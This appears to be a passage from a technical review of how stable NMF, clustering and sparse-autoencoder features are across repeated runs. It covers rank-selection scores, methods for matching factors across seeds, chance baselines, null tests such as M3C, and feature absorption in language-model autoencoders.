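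Both scores are still used despite these objections. *Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* calls them the most commonly used measures for choosing a rank, and *Non-negative matrix factorization using the R package nnmf* (2026) describes both as criteria offered by a widely known NMF package. They are a reasonable way to discard ranks at which the grouping is inconsistent between runs. Choosing between several stable ranks takes other evidence, as Brunet and colleagues' choice of rank 3 illustrates. *scICER*, which presents a tool for clustering single cells, cautions that a stable number of clusters need not be the best one biologically, and recommends checking it against marker genes and existing knowledge.

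### What the grouping leaves out

The consensus matrix records only which factor is strongest in each sample. This may lose little information when each tumour belongs to one type, but it works badly for mixtures, which NMF was designed for. *Compact representation of temporal processes in echosounder time series via matrix decomposition* (2020) applies NMF to sonar recordings of the ocean, where several daily patterns combine in a single day. Because the cophenetic coefficient treats each day as having only one pattern, the study chose its rank mainly by reconstruction error and used the coefficient only as a reference.

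A sample's strongest factor also depends on how the factors are scaled. Rescaling a factor leaves the product WH unchanged, but it can move a sample to another group. If a run divides the grass spectrum by three and triples the grass strengths, the patch that is 30% grass and 70% road has a grass strength of 0.9 and a road strength of 0.7, so it joins the grass group. Two runs could therefore disagree even if their factors differ only in scale.

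Yang and Seoighe note that Brunet and colleagues' algorithm does not fix the scale of the factors. They therefore divide each factor by its largest entry and multiply its strengths by the same number before comparing strengths. They also filtered out genes with similar values in all factors. With both changes, all 100 runs on the leukemia data matched the diagnoses of all 38 patients, at both rank 2 and rank 3. The two lymphoblastic samples that the original runs had always grouped with the myelogenous ones now matched their diagnoses too, which weakens the case that they were misdiagnosed. Yang and Seoighe chose this scaling because it agreed best with known labels across several datasets, so the perfect score partly reflects that choice. On one set of 188 colorectal tumours, their version did slightly worse than the original.

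Even on a common scale, runs can group the samples identically but find different factors. In the two-by-two example with a continuous range of exact solutions, the first sample is strongest in the first factor and the second sample in the second factor in every solution. If the data contained ten copies of each sample, the cophenetic correlation would be exactly 1, even though the first factor could be anything from (1, 0) to (2, 1). Conversely, a tiny change in the factors may move a sample with strengths of 0.50 and 0.49 to a different group.

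A factor that contributes a little to every sample but dominates none does not affect the consensus matrix, so it could differ in every run without lowering the score. Nearly all features in a sparse autoencoder would be in this position, because many are active on each token and only one can be the strongest.

The usual consensus matrix also weights every run equally, however poorly it fits, so a poor minimum that most runs reach will dominate the matrix. Gaujoux and Seoighe describe a variant by Frigyesi and colleagues that chooses the rank by comparison with randomised data, then weights each run by its relative error. The common procedure uses stability only to choose the rank, with 30 to 50 runs at each candidate rank. The analyst then makes about 200 further runs at the chosen rank and keeps the one with the lowest error. The published factors come from that single run, and the cophenetic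 coefficient does not show whether other runs found them.

Two runs with similar total error can still describe the data differently. Tunnell and colleagues factorised photographs of faces at rank 10 and compared runs whose total error was close to that of the median run. For a single face, the runs differed widely in how well they reconstructed individual pixels. They propose choosing ranks at which these differences are small, which measures stability without assigning samples to groups.

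### Scores for single samples

A single coefficient also hides where the disagreement lies. In the four-sample case only C moves, but neither 0.978 nor 0.76 reveals that.

Monti and colleagues had already defined scores for individual clusters and samples in 2003. A cluster's consensus is the average matrix entry over all pairs of its members, which is 1 for AB and 0.8 for CD. A sample's consensus with a cluster is its average entry with the cluster's other members. C scores 0.8 with its own cluster and 0.2 with AB, while D scores 0.8 with its own cluster and 0 with AB. The 0.2 shows that C joins AB in the runs where it separates from D. D has the same 0.8 as C, although only C changed clusters.

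*Assigning Confidence* (2026) avoids this problem by first matching the groups in one run to those in another. A sample's score is the share of all pairs of runs in which it stays in the matching group. A, B and D score 1. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and C stays in the matching group in 29 of them (28 among the eight majority runs and one between the other two), so it scores 0.64. *ERICA* (2026) summarises similar information by cluster, reporting how often a cluster's members return to it and which other clusters they move to.

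Such scores matter most for large datasets, where nobody can inspect the whole consensus matrix. In spatial transcriptomics, researchers measure gene activity at many spots across a slice of tissue and cluster the spots into regions. The matrix for 38 leukemia patients has 703 distinct pairs, while one for 10,000 spots would have about 50 million. *Scalable localization of clustering instability for spatial transcriptomics* (Wu, Nguyen and Molloy, 2026) introduced a score for how much each spot's assignment varies between seeds. For a fixed number of runs, computing time grows linearly with the number of spots. Mapping the scores onto the tissue shows where the clustering depends on the seed.

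Wu and colleagues compared repeated runs of seven clustering methods on 18 benchmark samples. Instability varied across each tissue section, and different methods tended to be unstable in the same places. This suggests that much of the instability comes from the tissue or the measurements rather than from any one algorithm. Wu and colleagues name mixed gene activity at the boundaries between regions as a possible reason. Less stable clusterings also tended to agree less with reference annotations. Instability affected later steps of the analysis too, as the list of genes found to differ between regions changed with the seed.

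The link with the annotations is better evidence for using stability than a high coefficient alone, because it compares stability with an outside standard. It is still a correlation, so some stable spots may be assigned to the wrong region. A spot on a boundary may also be unstable because it contains cells from both sides, and consistently assigning it to either region would then be misleading.

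## How are individual factors matched across runs?

The consensus matrix compares how runs group the samples. To check whether the same factors recur, an analyst has to compare the columns of W, or the directions in a dictionary. Their order is arbitrary, so the analyst must first decide which factor in one run corresponds to which in the other.

Every matching method needs a score for how similar two factors are and a rule for selecting pairs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) treats these choices separately. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the factors, which does not depend on their scale.

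### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

The simplest rule pairs each factor with the most similar factor in the other run. The average of these similarities is the mean maximum cosine similarity:

MMCS(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ),

where aᵢ are the m factors of run A and bⱼ those of run B. According to Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, the first public report on interpreting models with sparse autoencoders already used this score in 2022, to compare dictionaries with known features and with dictionaries of other sizes. Different sizes are no obstacle, because several factors in A can have the same nearest neighbour in B.

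This can also make two runs look too similar. Suppose that each run has two factors and that the cosines between them are

S = [[0.95, 0.30], [0.80, 0.20]],

with a row for each factor in A and a column for each factor in B. Both factors in A are closest to B's first factor. With a cutoff of 0.7, nearest-neighbour matching counts both as recovered, and the MMCS is 0.875. Yet nothing in A resembles B's second factor, whose best cosine is 0.30. Run A may have split one pattern in two and missed the other. Starting from B instead gives an MMCS of only 0.625. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions, which here gives 0.75.

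One-to-one matching uses each factor only once and chooses the pairing with the largest total similarity. The two possible pairings here have totals of 0.95 + 0.20 = 1.15 and 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10. The first total is larger, so A's first factor counts as recovered and its second, with a similarity of 0.20, does not. With 11 factors there are almost 40 million pairings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

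The pairing with the highest total may leave out the best-matched pair. If the 0.20 were 0.10, the totals would be 1.05 and 1.10, and the algorithm would choose the second pairing. A's first factor, which has a nearly perfect counterpart, would then be matched at 0.30 and count as lost, while A's second factor would count as recovered. Either pairing recovers one of the two factors, so the choice changes which factor is recovered but not how many.

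Song and colleagues average the absolute cosines over the best pairing and call the result the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/m) max over π of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|,

where π is any one-to-one pairing. In the original example it is 0.575. Because of the absolute value, two opposite directions count as identical. That suits methods in which the sign of a factor is arbitrary, but most sparse autoencoders allow only nonnegative strengths, so a feature and its opposite change the reconstruction in opposite ways. The signed cosine seems the better choice for them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses it for sparse autoencoders and keeps the absolute value for principal components. In NMF the two scores are the same, because no entry is negative.

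In large dictionaries, the choice between the two rules makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose compared them on autoencoders with 32,768 features. Most features had the same cosine under both rules, and the share that counted as recovered barely changed. Gerasimov and colleagues divided the number of features that matched under both rules by the number that matched under either, and got 0.978. Cases like the two-by-two example must therefore be rare in such dictionaries, but in an NMF with five factors, a single case would change the result for a fifth of them.

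### From one pair of runs to many

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has a decoder direction and an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both matchings give it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 for features with the same counterpart in both matchings and 0.33 for the rest, so disagreement between the matchings is a sign of a poor match.

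This rule gives a yes or no for a single pair of runs. Gerasimov and colleagues instead estimate how often a feature returns. They take one run as the anchor and look for each of its features in N other runs. The estimated reappearance probability of feature i is

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs containing a feature with cosine ≥ 0.7 to feature i) / N.

In their main experiment, N was 95. They call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in no more than four). If the runs are independent, the standard error of p̂ is at most about 0.05. The rule uses only nearest neighbours and decoder directions, so it is easier to satisfy than the rule for shared features.

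### Stability-driven NMF

In NMF, the similarity of factors across runs can also guide the choice of rank. Siqi Wu and colleagues introduced stability-driven NMF in 2016 for images of gene activity in fruit fly embryos. The method runs NMF many times at each rank k, computes a dissimilarity for every pair of runs and averages these values into an instability score. The rank with the lowest score wins. If Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between factor i in one run and factor j in the other, the dissimilarity is

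(1/2k) × (2k − Σᵢ maxⱼ Cᵢⱼ − Σⱼ maxᵢ Cᵢⱼ).

This Amari-type error is one minus the nearest-neighbour similarity averaged over both directions. If the numbers in the two-by-two example are correlations, the row maxima are 0.95 and 0.80 and the column maxima are 0.95 and 0.30. These four maxima add up to 3, so the dissimilarity is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25, compared with 0.425 under one-to-one matching.

In *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions*, Cahill, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the activity of 4,345 genes at 55,954 points in the adult mouse brain. They tried ranks from 8 to 30, with 100 runs at each. All the runs had the same starting point and each used a different bootstrap sample of the data, so they were not random restarts. (They presumably resampled genes, because factors must map the same points to be comparable.)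 Instability was lowest at rank 11, at 0.020, compared with 0.04 at rank 12, 0.03 at rank 13 and 0.14 at rank 30. The Hungarian and Amari-type scores both selected rank 11.

When Cahill and colleagues varied only the random start, the instability fell to less than a millionth of that level, so restarts alone would have made the factors look almost perfectly stable. Either NMF reaches practically the same solution from any start on these data, or the starts hardly differed. The second explanation is possible because the software they used normally computes its starting point from the data.

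They compared the factors with an anatomical atlas in which experts had marked 868 regions. For each factor, they searched all single regions and all combinations of two or three neighbouring regions, more than 1.8 million candidates, for the highest correlation. One factor best matched the thalamus alone (0.88), another the cerebellar cortex alone (0.92), and a third a combination of three parts of the striatum (0.89). The best matches averaged 0.73. Some high correlations are to be expected with so many candidates, and the patterns from principal component analysis reached 0.63 in the same kind of search, although their instability was about 0.25. The more stable method therefore matched the anatomy only moderately better.

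The eleventh factor had a best correlation of only 0.37, and Cahill and colleagues attribute it to noisy measurements throughout the brain. Yet it must have recurred fairly consistently across runs, because the average instability was 0.020, which adds up to 0.22 over 11 factors. Even if this factor caused all of that instability, its average correlation between runs was at least 0.78.

The result also doesn't mean that the mouse brain has 11 regions. In *Data-driven fine-grained region discovery in the mouse brain with transformers*, Lee, Dubuc and colleagues (2025) used a neural network and clustering to divide the brain into 25, 354 and 670 regions, the same numbers as at three levels of the atlas. They compared the cell types in these regions with those in the atlas regions by nearest neighbour and by one-to-one matching. They also found up to 100 regions that were nearly perfectly consistent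 across four mice, which is a stronger test than resampling a single dataset.

### Cutoffs and averages

A cutoff of 0.7 is lenient. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which only 49% of a feature's squared length lies along its counterpart. Two features on opposite sides of an anchor feature can both match it and still be at right angles to each other, so a feature with a reappearance probability of 1 may have matches that do not match one another.

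Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis with a range of cutoffs. As the cutoff rose, the share of stable features fell for every design they tested, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same. Comparisons between designs therefore depend less on the cutoff than any single percentage does. The cutoff also matters less when few features lie near it, as in the dictionaries of Paulo and Belrose, where the matched cosines form two clusters, one high and one low.

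An average needs no cutoff, but it hides differences between features. A PW-MCC of 0.80 could mean that every feature has a cosine of 0.80, or that 80% of them return exactly and the rest have no counterpart. In the Pythia-160M dictionaries of Song and colleagues, the average was about 0.80, but the cosines of individual pairs ranged from 0.07 to nearly 1. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) compares dictionaries that differ in size rather than seed. In the deeper layers, the mean nearest-neighbour cosine stayed at about 0.90, but only 55% to 65% of features passed a cutoff of 0.9.

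The score also depends on which features are averaged. Some features in a trained autoencoder are dead, meaning they never activate. They contribute nothing to reconstructions, but poor matches between them still lower the score. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* therefore labels a feature as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1. Paulo and Belrose disagree with Song and colleagues about which designs are most stable, and Brzozowski and Chung relay a suggestion that different numbers of dead features explain part of the disagreement.

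### Similarity by chance

Unrelated factors can also be similar by chance, especially in low dimensions. Among ten random directions in a plane, the nearest to any given direction is on average about 16 degrees away, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.96. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04 in absolute value. But nearest-neighbour matching selects the largest of many cosines, which is about 0.17 for a dictionary of 8,192 random directions.

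Liu derived this chance level in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, and the result was within 0.03% of simulated values. In a small transformer with 128 dimensions, trained on arithmetic modulo 113, dictionaries from different seeds reached an MMCS of 0.73. That was 2.44 times chance, which implies a chance level of about 0.30. At one layer of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, well-trained dictionaries reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. Raw scores from models of different widths are therefore not comparable. Every stability score also needs its own random baseline, as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* argues. In its experiments, the directions' similarity could still be within 1.5% of chance when the reconstruction error seemed to have settled.

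A score far above chance can be temporary. When Liu reset dead features during training, the MMCS jumped to 0.888 after ten passes through the data, then fell below that of runs without resets.

The chance level is higher still if the factors have only nonnegative entries, as in NMF. Two long, unrelated factors with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, so they would pass a cutoff of 0.7 and be counted as the same. Subtracting each factor's mean first, as the Pearson correlation does, brings the expected value to zero.

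Brzozowski and Chung describe a similar problem in neural networks, where the average activation may lie far from zero. They clustered activations of Pythia-160M and found an average cosine of 0.36 between two cluster centres, which fell to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. A dictionary whose directions stay close to the mean activation, for instance because it builds features from cluster centres, will therefore look more stable than it is.

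A random dictionary is also an easy baseline to beat, because it is untrained. Comparing against it does not measure what share of artefacts are stable.

### Different factors, same subspace

Two runs can find the same region of activation space without having a single matching feature. Suppose that one run has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that the other run has

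(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

These are also at right angles to one another. Every cosine between the two sets is either 2/3 or −1/3, so no pair of features reaches a cutoff of 0.7, and all three features have a reappearance probability of zero. But both sets span the same space, because each feature in one set is a linear combination of the features in the other.

Gerasimov and colleagues measure this kind of agreement by comparing subspaces. They take a group of features from one run, such as the unstable ones, and use a singular value decomposition to find the r directions that capture most of the group's squared length. They then calculate how much of the corresponding group in another run lies within these directions:

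share = ‖PX‖² / ‖X‖².

The columns of X are the features of the second run, P projects them onto the r directions from the first run, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. In the example, with r = 3, the share is 1.

Here too, some of the share could be due to chance, because r directions in a d-dimensional space capture r/d of random features on average. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, three directions would capture 0.4%, but 384 would capture half. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore compare the share with what the second run's own best r directions would capture. By this standard, the subspaces of their unstable features recurred across runs.

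Two runs' features can span the same subspace without being interchangeable. With nonnegative strengths, the first run's features can produce only points with nonnegative coordinates, while the second run's features can also produce (2, 2, −1)/3. Comparing the subspaces does not reveal this difference.

### Comparing activations

Two features can also have the same decoder direction but respond to different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, copied autoencoders trained on image models and swapped the encoder vectors among the features while leaving the decoder directions unchanged. Matching by direction gave a cosine of 1 for every feature, although the features now responded to the wrong parts of the images. Reappearance probability and PW-MCC would not detect this change when calculated from decoder directions, but the rule for shared features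 would because it also compares the encoder vectors.

Features can also be matched by their activations. The analyst runs both autoencoders on the same inputs, records how strongly each feature activates on each input, and pairs the features with the most similar records. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this with 50,000 images and the Hungarian algorithm. For one design, MP-SAE, the mean cosine between matched directions was 0.694 when the matching used directions and 0.644 when it used activations. The ranking of the designs was the same either way. However, the correlation between the activations of matched MP-SAE features was below 0.3 under both matchings, so fairly similar directions did not guarantee similar activations. Matching by activations also depends on the inputs, and a rare feature may be active on too few of them for a reliable comparison.

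Li combines the two kinds of comparison. Li takes the squared difference between what two features add to the reconstruction, summed over all inputs, and divides it by the squared size of what the first one adds. The result is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths, and r is the length of the second list divided by that of the first. If c is 0.95, ρ is 0.6 and r is 1, the error is 0.86. Li's limit for treating two features as equivalent is 0.25. Even with the most favourable r, this requires c × ρ to be at least 0.87. A pair of features with a direction cosine of 0.7 can therefore never qualify, however similar their activations.

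Li also removed each feature and its match in turn and compared the resulting changes in the image model's output. With the same limit of 0.25, between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. At one layer, 512 pairs had encoder and decoder cosines that both exceeded 0.7, but 208 of them failed. The error formula, which can be computed without running the later layers, wrongly predicted the outcome for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images.

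During training, factors from different runs may also become similar in direction before they become similar in activation and function. In *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, longer training made the directions from different seeds more alike, but the measures based on activations and function lagged behind.

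## Can factors be stable when the data lack the structure they suggest?

Repeated runs of a clustering algorithm can divide data in almost exactly the same way even when the data contain no groups. The algorithm has to divide the data somewhere, and the shape of the data can lead every run to the same division. Factors can also be stable because all the runs share a flaw in their data, settings or starting point.

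### Stable clusters in data without clusters

Simulations published in 2014 showed that consensus clustering can find stable clusters in data that have none. In the first, about 300 samples were spread evenly over a disc. The researchers divided them with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each sample to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats. They did this 250 times for each K, each time on a random 80% of the samples. The consensus matrices looked stable with two to four clusters, and even more stable with seven or eight. In the second simulation, 100 samples formed a square, and the most stable division had four clusters, probably because each corner held one cluster in place.

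A third simulation started from real gene activity data from 202 glioblastomas, which are aggressive brain tumours. An earlier study had divided these tumours into four subtypes by consensus clustering. The researchers generated 50 artificial datasets with the same correlations between genes but no clusters. At K = 4, a typical artificial dataset gave a consensus matrix as clean as that of the real tumours. The clean matrix is therefore not evidence for the four subtypes, though they may still exist.

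The artificial data even passed a common validation test. The researchers took the 551 genes that best separated the four groups in one artificial dataset and looked at the same genes in nine others. The same four-block pattern appeared in all nine, because the correlations between the genes were present in those datasets too.

The same work introduced the proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC), the share of sample pairs whose entry in the consensus matrix lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Lower is better. In the earlier example with four samples, the six pairs had entries of 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. Three of the six are ambiguous, so the PAC is 0.5.

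PAC has its own bias, towards high K. In *M3C*, John, Watson and colleagues (2020) simulated data with a single cluster and tried every K from 2 to 10. PAC fell steadily as K rose, so it favoured ten clusters. The cophenetic coefficient of NMF had the opposite bias and was highest at two.

Chance explains part of the bias in PAC and may also explain why the dispersion coefficient rises at high ranks. With 20 equally large random groups, any two samples would be grouped together in about 5% of runs, so PAC would be close to its perfect score of 0. The coefficient's bias towards two groups is harder to explain. It may arise because two groups have only one boundary between them, so fewer samples lie close enough to a boundary to change sides.

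The coefficient behaved similarly on real tumours. It was highest at rank 2 in four of five datasets where John and colleagues did find significant structure. A peak at rank 2, like the one in the leukemia data of Brunet and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence for two classes. The better evidence in the leukemia data is that the classes matched the patients' diagnoses.

### A test against simulated data

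John and colleagues' method, M3C, estimates how stable the clusters would be if the data formed a single cloud. It first finds the principal components of the data, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much of the variation lies along them. It then replaces the samples' positions along each component with random numbers from a normal distribution with the same spread, and converts the result back into gene activity. The new dataset has much the same correlations between genes as the original, but its samples form one Gaussian cloud. M3C makes 100 such datasets, runs consensus clustering on each, and calculates for each K

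p = (number of null datasets with a PAC at or below the real one + 1) / (100 + 1).

With 100 null scores, the smallest p-value that can be calculated directly is 1/101, or about 0.01. To estimate smaller values, M3C fits a beta distribution to those scores. For data simulated with four clusters, John and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰. A value that small depends on the shape of the fitted curve far beyond any of the null scores, so its exact size means little.

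They then reanalysed seven published datasets.

| Data | Original method | Groups reported | Groups found by M3C | Lowest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma | Consensus clustering | 4 | 4 | 0.00059 |
| Ovarian cancer | NMF | 4 | 5 | 0.0078 |
| Lung cancer | NMF | 4 | 2 | 0.0018 |
| Breast cancer (microRNA) | NMF | 7 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Diffuse glioma | Consensus clustering | 4 | 8 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
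| Lupus | Hierarchical clustering | 7 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Pheochromocytoma | Consensus clustering | 4 | 6 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The breast cancer data measured microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes, and the original study used NMF to define seven subtypes. M3C found no significant structure at any K. Even at the best K, 4, roughly a quarter of the null datasets would be at least as stable as the real data. This is a good reason to doubt the seven subtypes, but it does not disprove them, because M3C grouped the samples with its own clustering algorithm and so did not test the NMF factors. It can also miss clusters that overlap heavily.

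A small p-value indicates only that the data probably did not come from one Gaussian cloud. The cause could be clusters, but it could also be skew or outliers. Nor does a small p-value confirm a particular number of clusters. John and colleagues point out that the test does not formally compare one K with another and that a significant result may not reproduce in new patients. In the five datasets with significant structure, M3C agreed with the published number of clusters only for glioblastoma. M3C also tests several values of K, so the chance that at least one of them is significant by accident is higher than 5%.

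The null datasets are less useful for judging NMF factors than for judging clusters. Suppose every tumour mixes two programmes of gene activity in continuously varying proportions. Both programmes are real, but the tumours may not form separate clusters. M3C's null data preserve the correlations that the programmes create, so M3C cannot test whether the programmes exist.

M3C's main advantage is that it can report "no clusters". On simulated data with two to six true clusters, choosing K by the p-value was about as accurate as choosing it by PAC alone. Choosing K by the logarithm of the ratio of the average null PAC to the real PAC was about 10% more accurate than either. On data with a single cluster, however, the p-values distinguished real from false structure, but this log-ratio score could not.

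### Why the wrong number of clusters can be stable

*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) provides a theoretical explanation for why the disc and the square gave stable clusters. It covers algorithms that always find the best value of their objective. If the objective has a single best solution, such an algorithm will divide two large samples from the same population in the same way, because both clusterings approach that solution as the samples grow. If the population is symmetric and has several best solutions that mirror one another, different samples lead to different solutions. Neither result depends on whether the number of clusters is correct.

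K-means places K centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best solution cuts the interval into K equal pieces. This solution is unique, so k-means is stable for every K, even though the data have no clusters.

Ordinary k-means, which can stop at a local minimum, is stable here too. With two centres and a boundary at b, each centre moves to the middle of its piece, at b/2 and (1 + b)/2. The new boundary lies halfway between them, at (1 + 2b)/4. A run that starts with a boundary at 0.9 moves it to 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and so on towards 0.5. All other starting boundaries also end at 0.5, so restarts agree on two clusters even though the data have none.

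Ben-David and colleagues give another example, in which points fill two intervals evenly, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With three centres, k-means has to split one of the two real clusters. If both contain the same number of points, splitting either is equally good and the result is unstable. If the right interval contains 51% of the points, the average squared distance from each point to its centre is about 0.82 when the algorithm splits the right interval and 0.84 when it splits the left. The best solution is now unique and therefore stable, even though the data have only two clusters. Because real data are rarely exactly symmetric, they concluded that stability is poorly suited to choosing the number of clusters.

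*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic for k-means in practice. Ordinary k-means does not always find the best solution, and this can help to reveal that the number of clusters is wrong. In the example with 51% of the points on the right, a run that starts with two centres in the left interval will keep them there and stop at the slightly worse solution, while other runs will split the right interval. This disagreement is a sign that three centres are too many.

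In *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009) proved a version of this for two well-separated Gaussian clusters on a line, assuming unlimited data. If at least one centre starts near the middle of each cluster, the centres stay in the clusters where they started. Every such run with two centres therefore finds the two clusters, while a run with three splits whichever cluster received the extra centre. When each cluster is equally likely to receive it, about half the runs split one cluster and half the other.

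The starting procedure matters because centres chosen purely at random may leave a cluster without one. Bubeck and colleagues analyse a procedure that first draws more centres than it needs, runs one step of k-means and discards those with few points assigned to them. It then picks remaining centres that are far apart. They prove that this places at least one centre in each cluster with high probability if there are at least as many centres as clusters.

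When k-means has fewer centres than the data have clusters, its solution can be either stable or unstable across restarts. In an example by von Luxburg, k-means has to divide three round clusters into two groups. The clusters lie at three corners of a rectangle, two at the top and one at the bottom left. If they hold equal numbers of points, nearly every run merges the top two, which are closest together, so the solution is stable even though two is the wrong number of clusters. If the top right cluster holds 60% of the points and the others 20% each, the solution is unstable, because some runs merge the top two and others the left two.

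These results support using restarts to detect when an analyst has asked for too many clusters. But they assume that well-separated clusters exist, so they do not show that stable clusters are real. In the evenly filled interval, for example, the clusters are stable but not real. Von Luxburg expects the results to hold for around ten clusters, but not for around 100. Sparse autoencoders have thousands of features, far outside this range, and are not clustering algorithms.

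Rerunning an algorithm on one fixed dataset cannot reveal "jittering", which von Luxburg describes as a source of instability besides the jumps between local minima. In jittering, the boundaries shift slightly because each sample from the population is different. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) proved that jittering can be large only if many points lie close to a boundary. But many points can lie close to a boundary without much jittering, so little jittering does not prove that the boundary runs through a gap. Von Luxburg suspects that jumping usually affects stability more than jittering does.

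### What every restart shares

Restarts keep the data, the preprocessing, the rank and the objective the same, so they cannot reveal a problem with any of these. If half the tumours came from a hospital with different equipment, a factor that separates the two hospitals could appear in every run. It would also pass M3C's test, because the two groups do differ, though not for a biological reason. DNA sequencing errors can also produce stable patterns of apparent mutations.

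Preprocessing can determine which groups are stable. For example, two leukemia samples changed groups after Yang and Seoighe rescaled the data and filtered the genes. Within each version of the analysis, the pair was placed the same way in every run, so stability could not have helped an analyst choose between the two versions.

The rank can cause the same problem, as the example with three centres and two clusters showed. Analysts can easily vary the rank, and most do, but they usually choose among ranks by the same stability score.

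The objective is harder to question, because the algorithm is supposed to minimise it. If a misleading factor lowers the loss, better optimisation will make it appear in more restarts. Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders may be an example.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. One of its features was active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". A second feature, specific to "short", was active instead, and its direction had absorbed some of the "starts with S" direction. Someone who inspected the first feature would probably take it for a detector of words that begin with S and not notice the exceptions.

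Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model used the absorbed part. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off each active feature in turn. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption arises because "short" always begins with S. Let f₁ be the direction for "begins with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is then f₁ + f₂. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction reconstructs this vector with two strengths of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the feature for "short" instead has the direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2, it can reconstruct the vector exactly by itself with a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty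 to about 1.41.

In one experiment with artificial data, the general property was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Absorption lowers the average L1 penalty on these two features from 0.30 to about 0.27 when the absorbing direction's length is fixed at 1, as in standard training. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the penalty falls to 0.25 because they let that direction be longer. The autoencoder they trained on these data learned the absorbed solution. When the two properties occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered both exactly.

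The absorbed direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true one, just above the usual cutoff of 0.7, so an analyst using that cutoff would count it as correct.

Later theoretical work supports the idea that absorption comes from the objective. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts produce absorption at partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the dictionary alone does not reduce the loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reviews experiments on artificial data and finds the same general pattern. Ordinary autoencoders can recover the true features in favourable conditions but fail in characteristic ways when the features form a hierarchy.

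*HiPACE* (2026) uses the term absorption for a related case, in which one direction for a family such as fruit replaces separate features for apple, banana and pear. Suppose that k members of the family are active and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Using only the shared direction adds α²k to the reconstruction error but saves k − 1 active features. If each active feature costs λ, the shared direction is cheaper when

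λ > α²k/(k − 1).

With three active members and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Above it, an autoencoder that minimises this loss will learn the shared direction even though the separate features exist.

Absorption could produce stable but misleading features, because if it lowers the loss, it should occur under every seed. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. This shows that absorption is common, but no published test appears to show whether the same features absorb the same general properties when only the seed changes. The objective may favour absorption in general while the starting values determine which words a feature misses.

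Paulo and Belrose provide indirect evidence. They concluded that absorption is not the main reason autoencoders with different seeds disagree. Absorption increases when fewer features are active and when training lasts longer, but both changes made their dictionaries more alike. We would expect this if absorption were stable, but sparsity and training time affect much else too. A larger dictionary, which also increases absorption, made the runs less alike. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own autoencoders, although they caution that the usual measure may not suit the part of the model they studied.

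### A shared starting point

The public autoencoders that Chanin and colleagues tested came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the collection used the same initialisation seed. Similarities between these autoencoders may therefore come partly from their starting values.

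Before training, two autoencoders with the same size, design and seed would have identical dictionaries, and every pair of matched features would have a cosine of 1. Training changes the directions but may not erase this similarity. Suppose half of each feature's squared length still comes from its starting direction and the other half is unrelated between the two runs. Matching features then have a cosine of 0.5, far more than expected by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Features that are never active hardly move during training and could still match almost perfectly.

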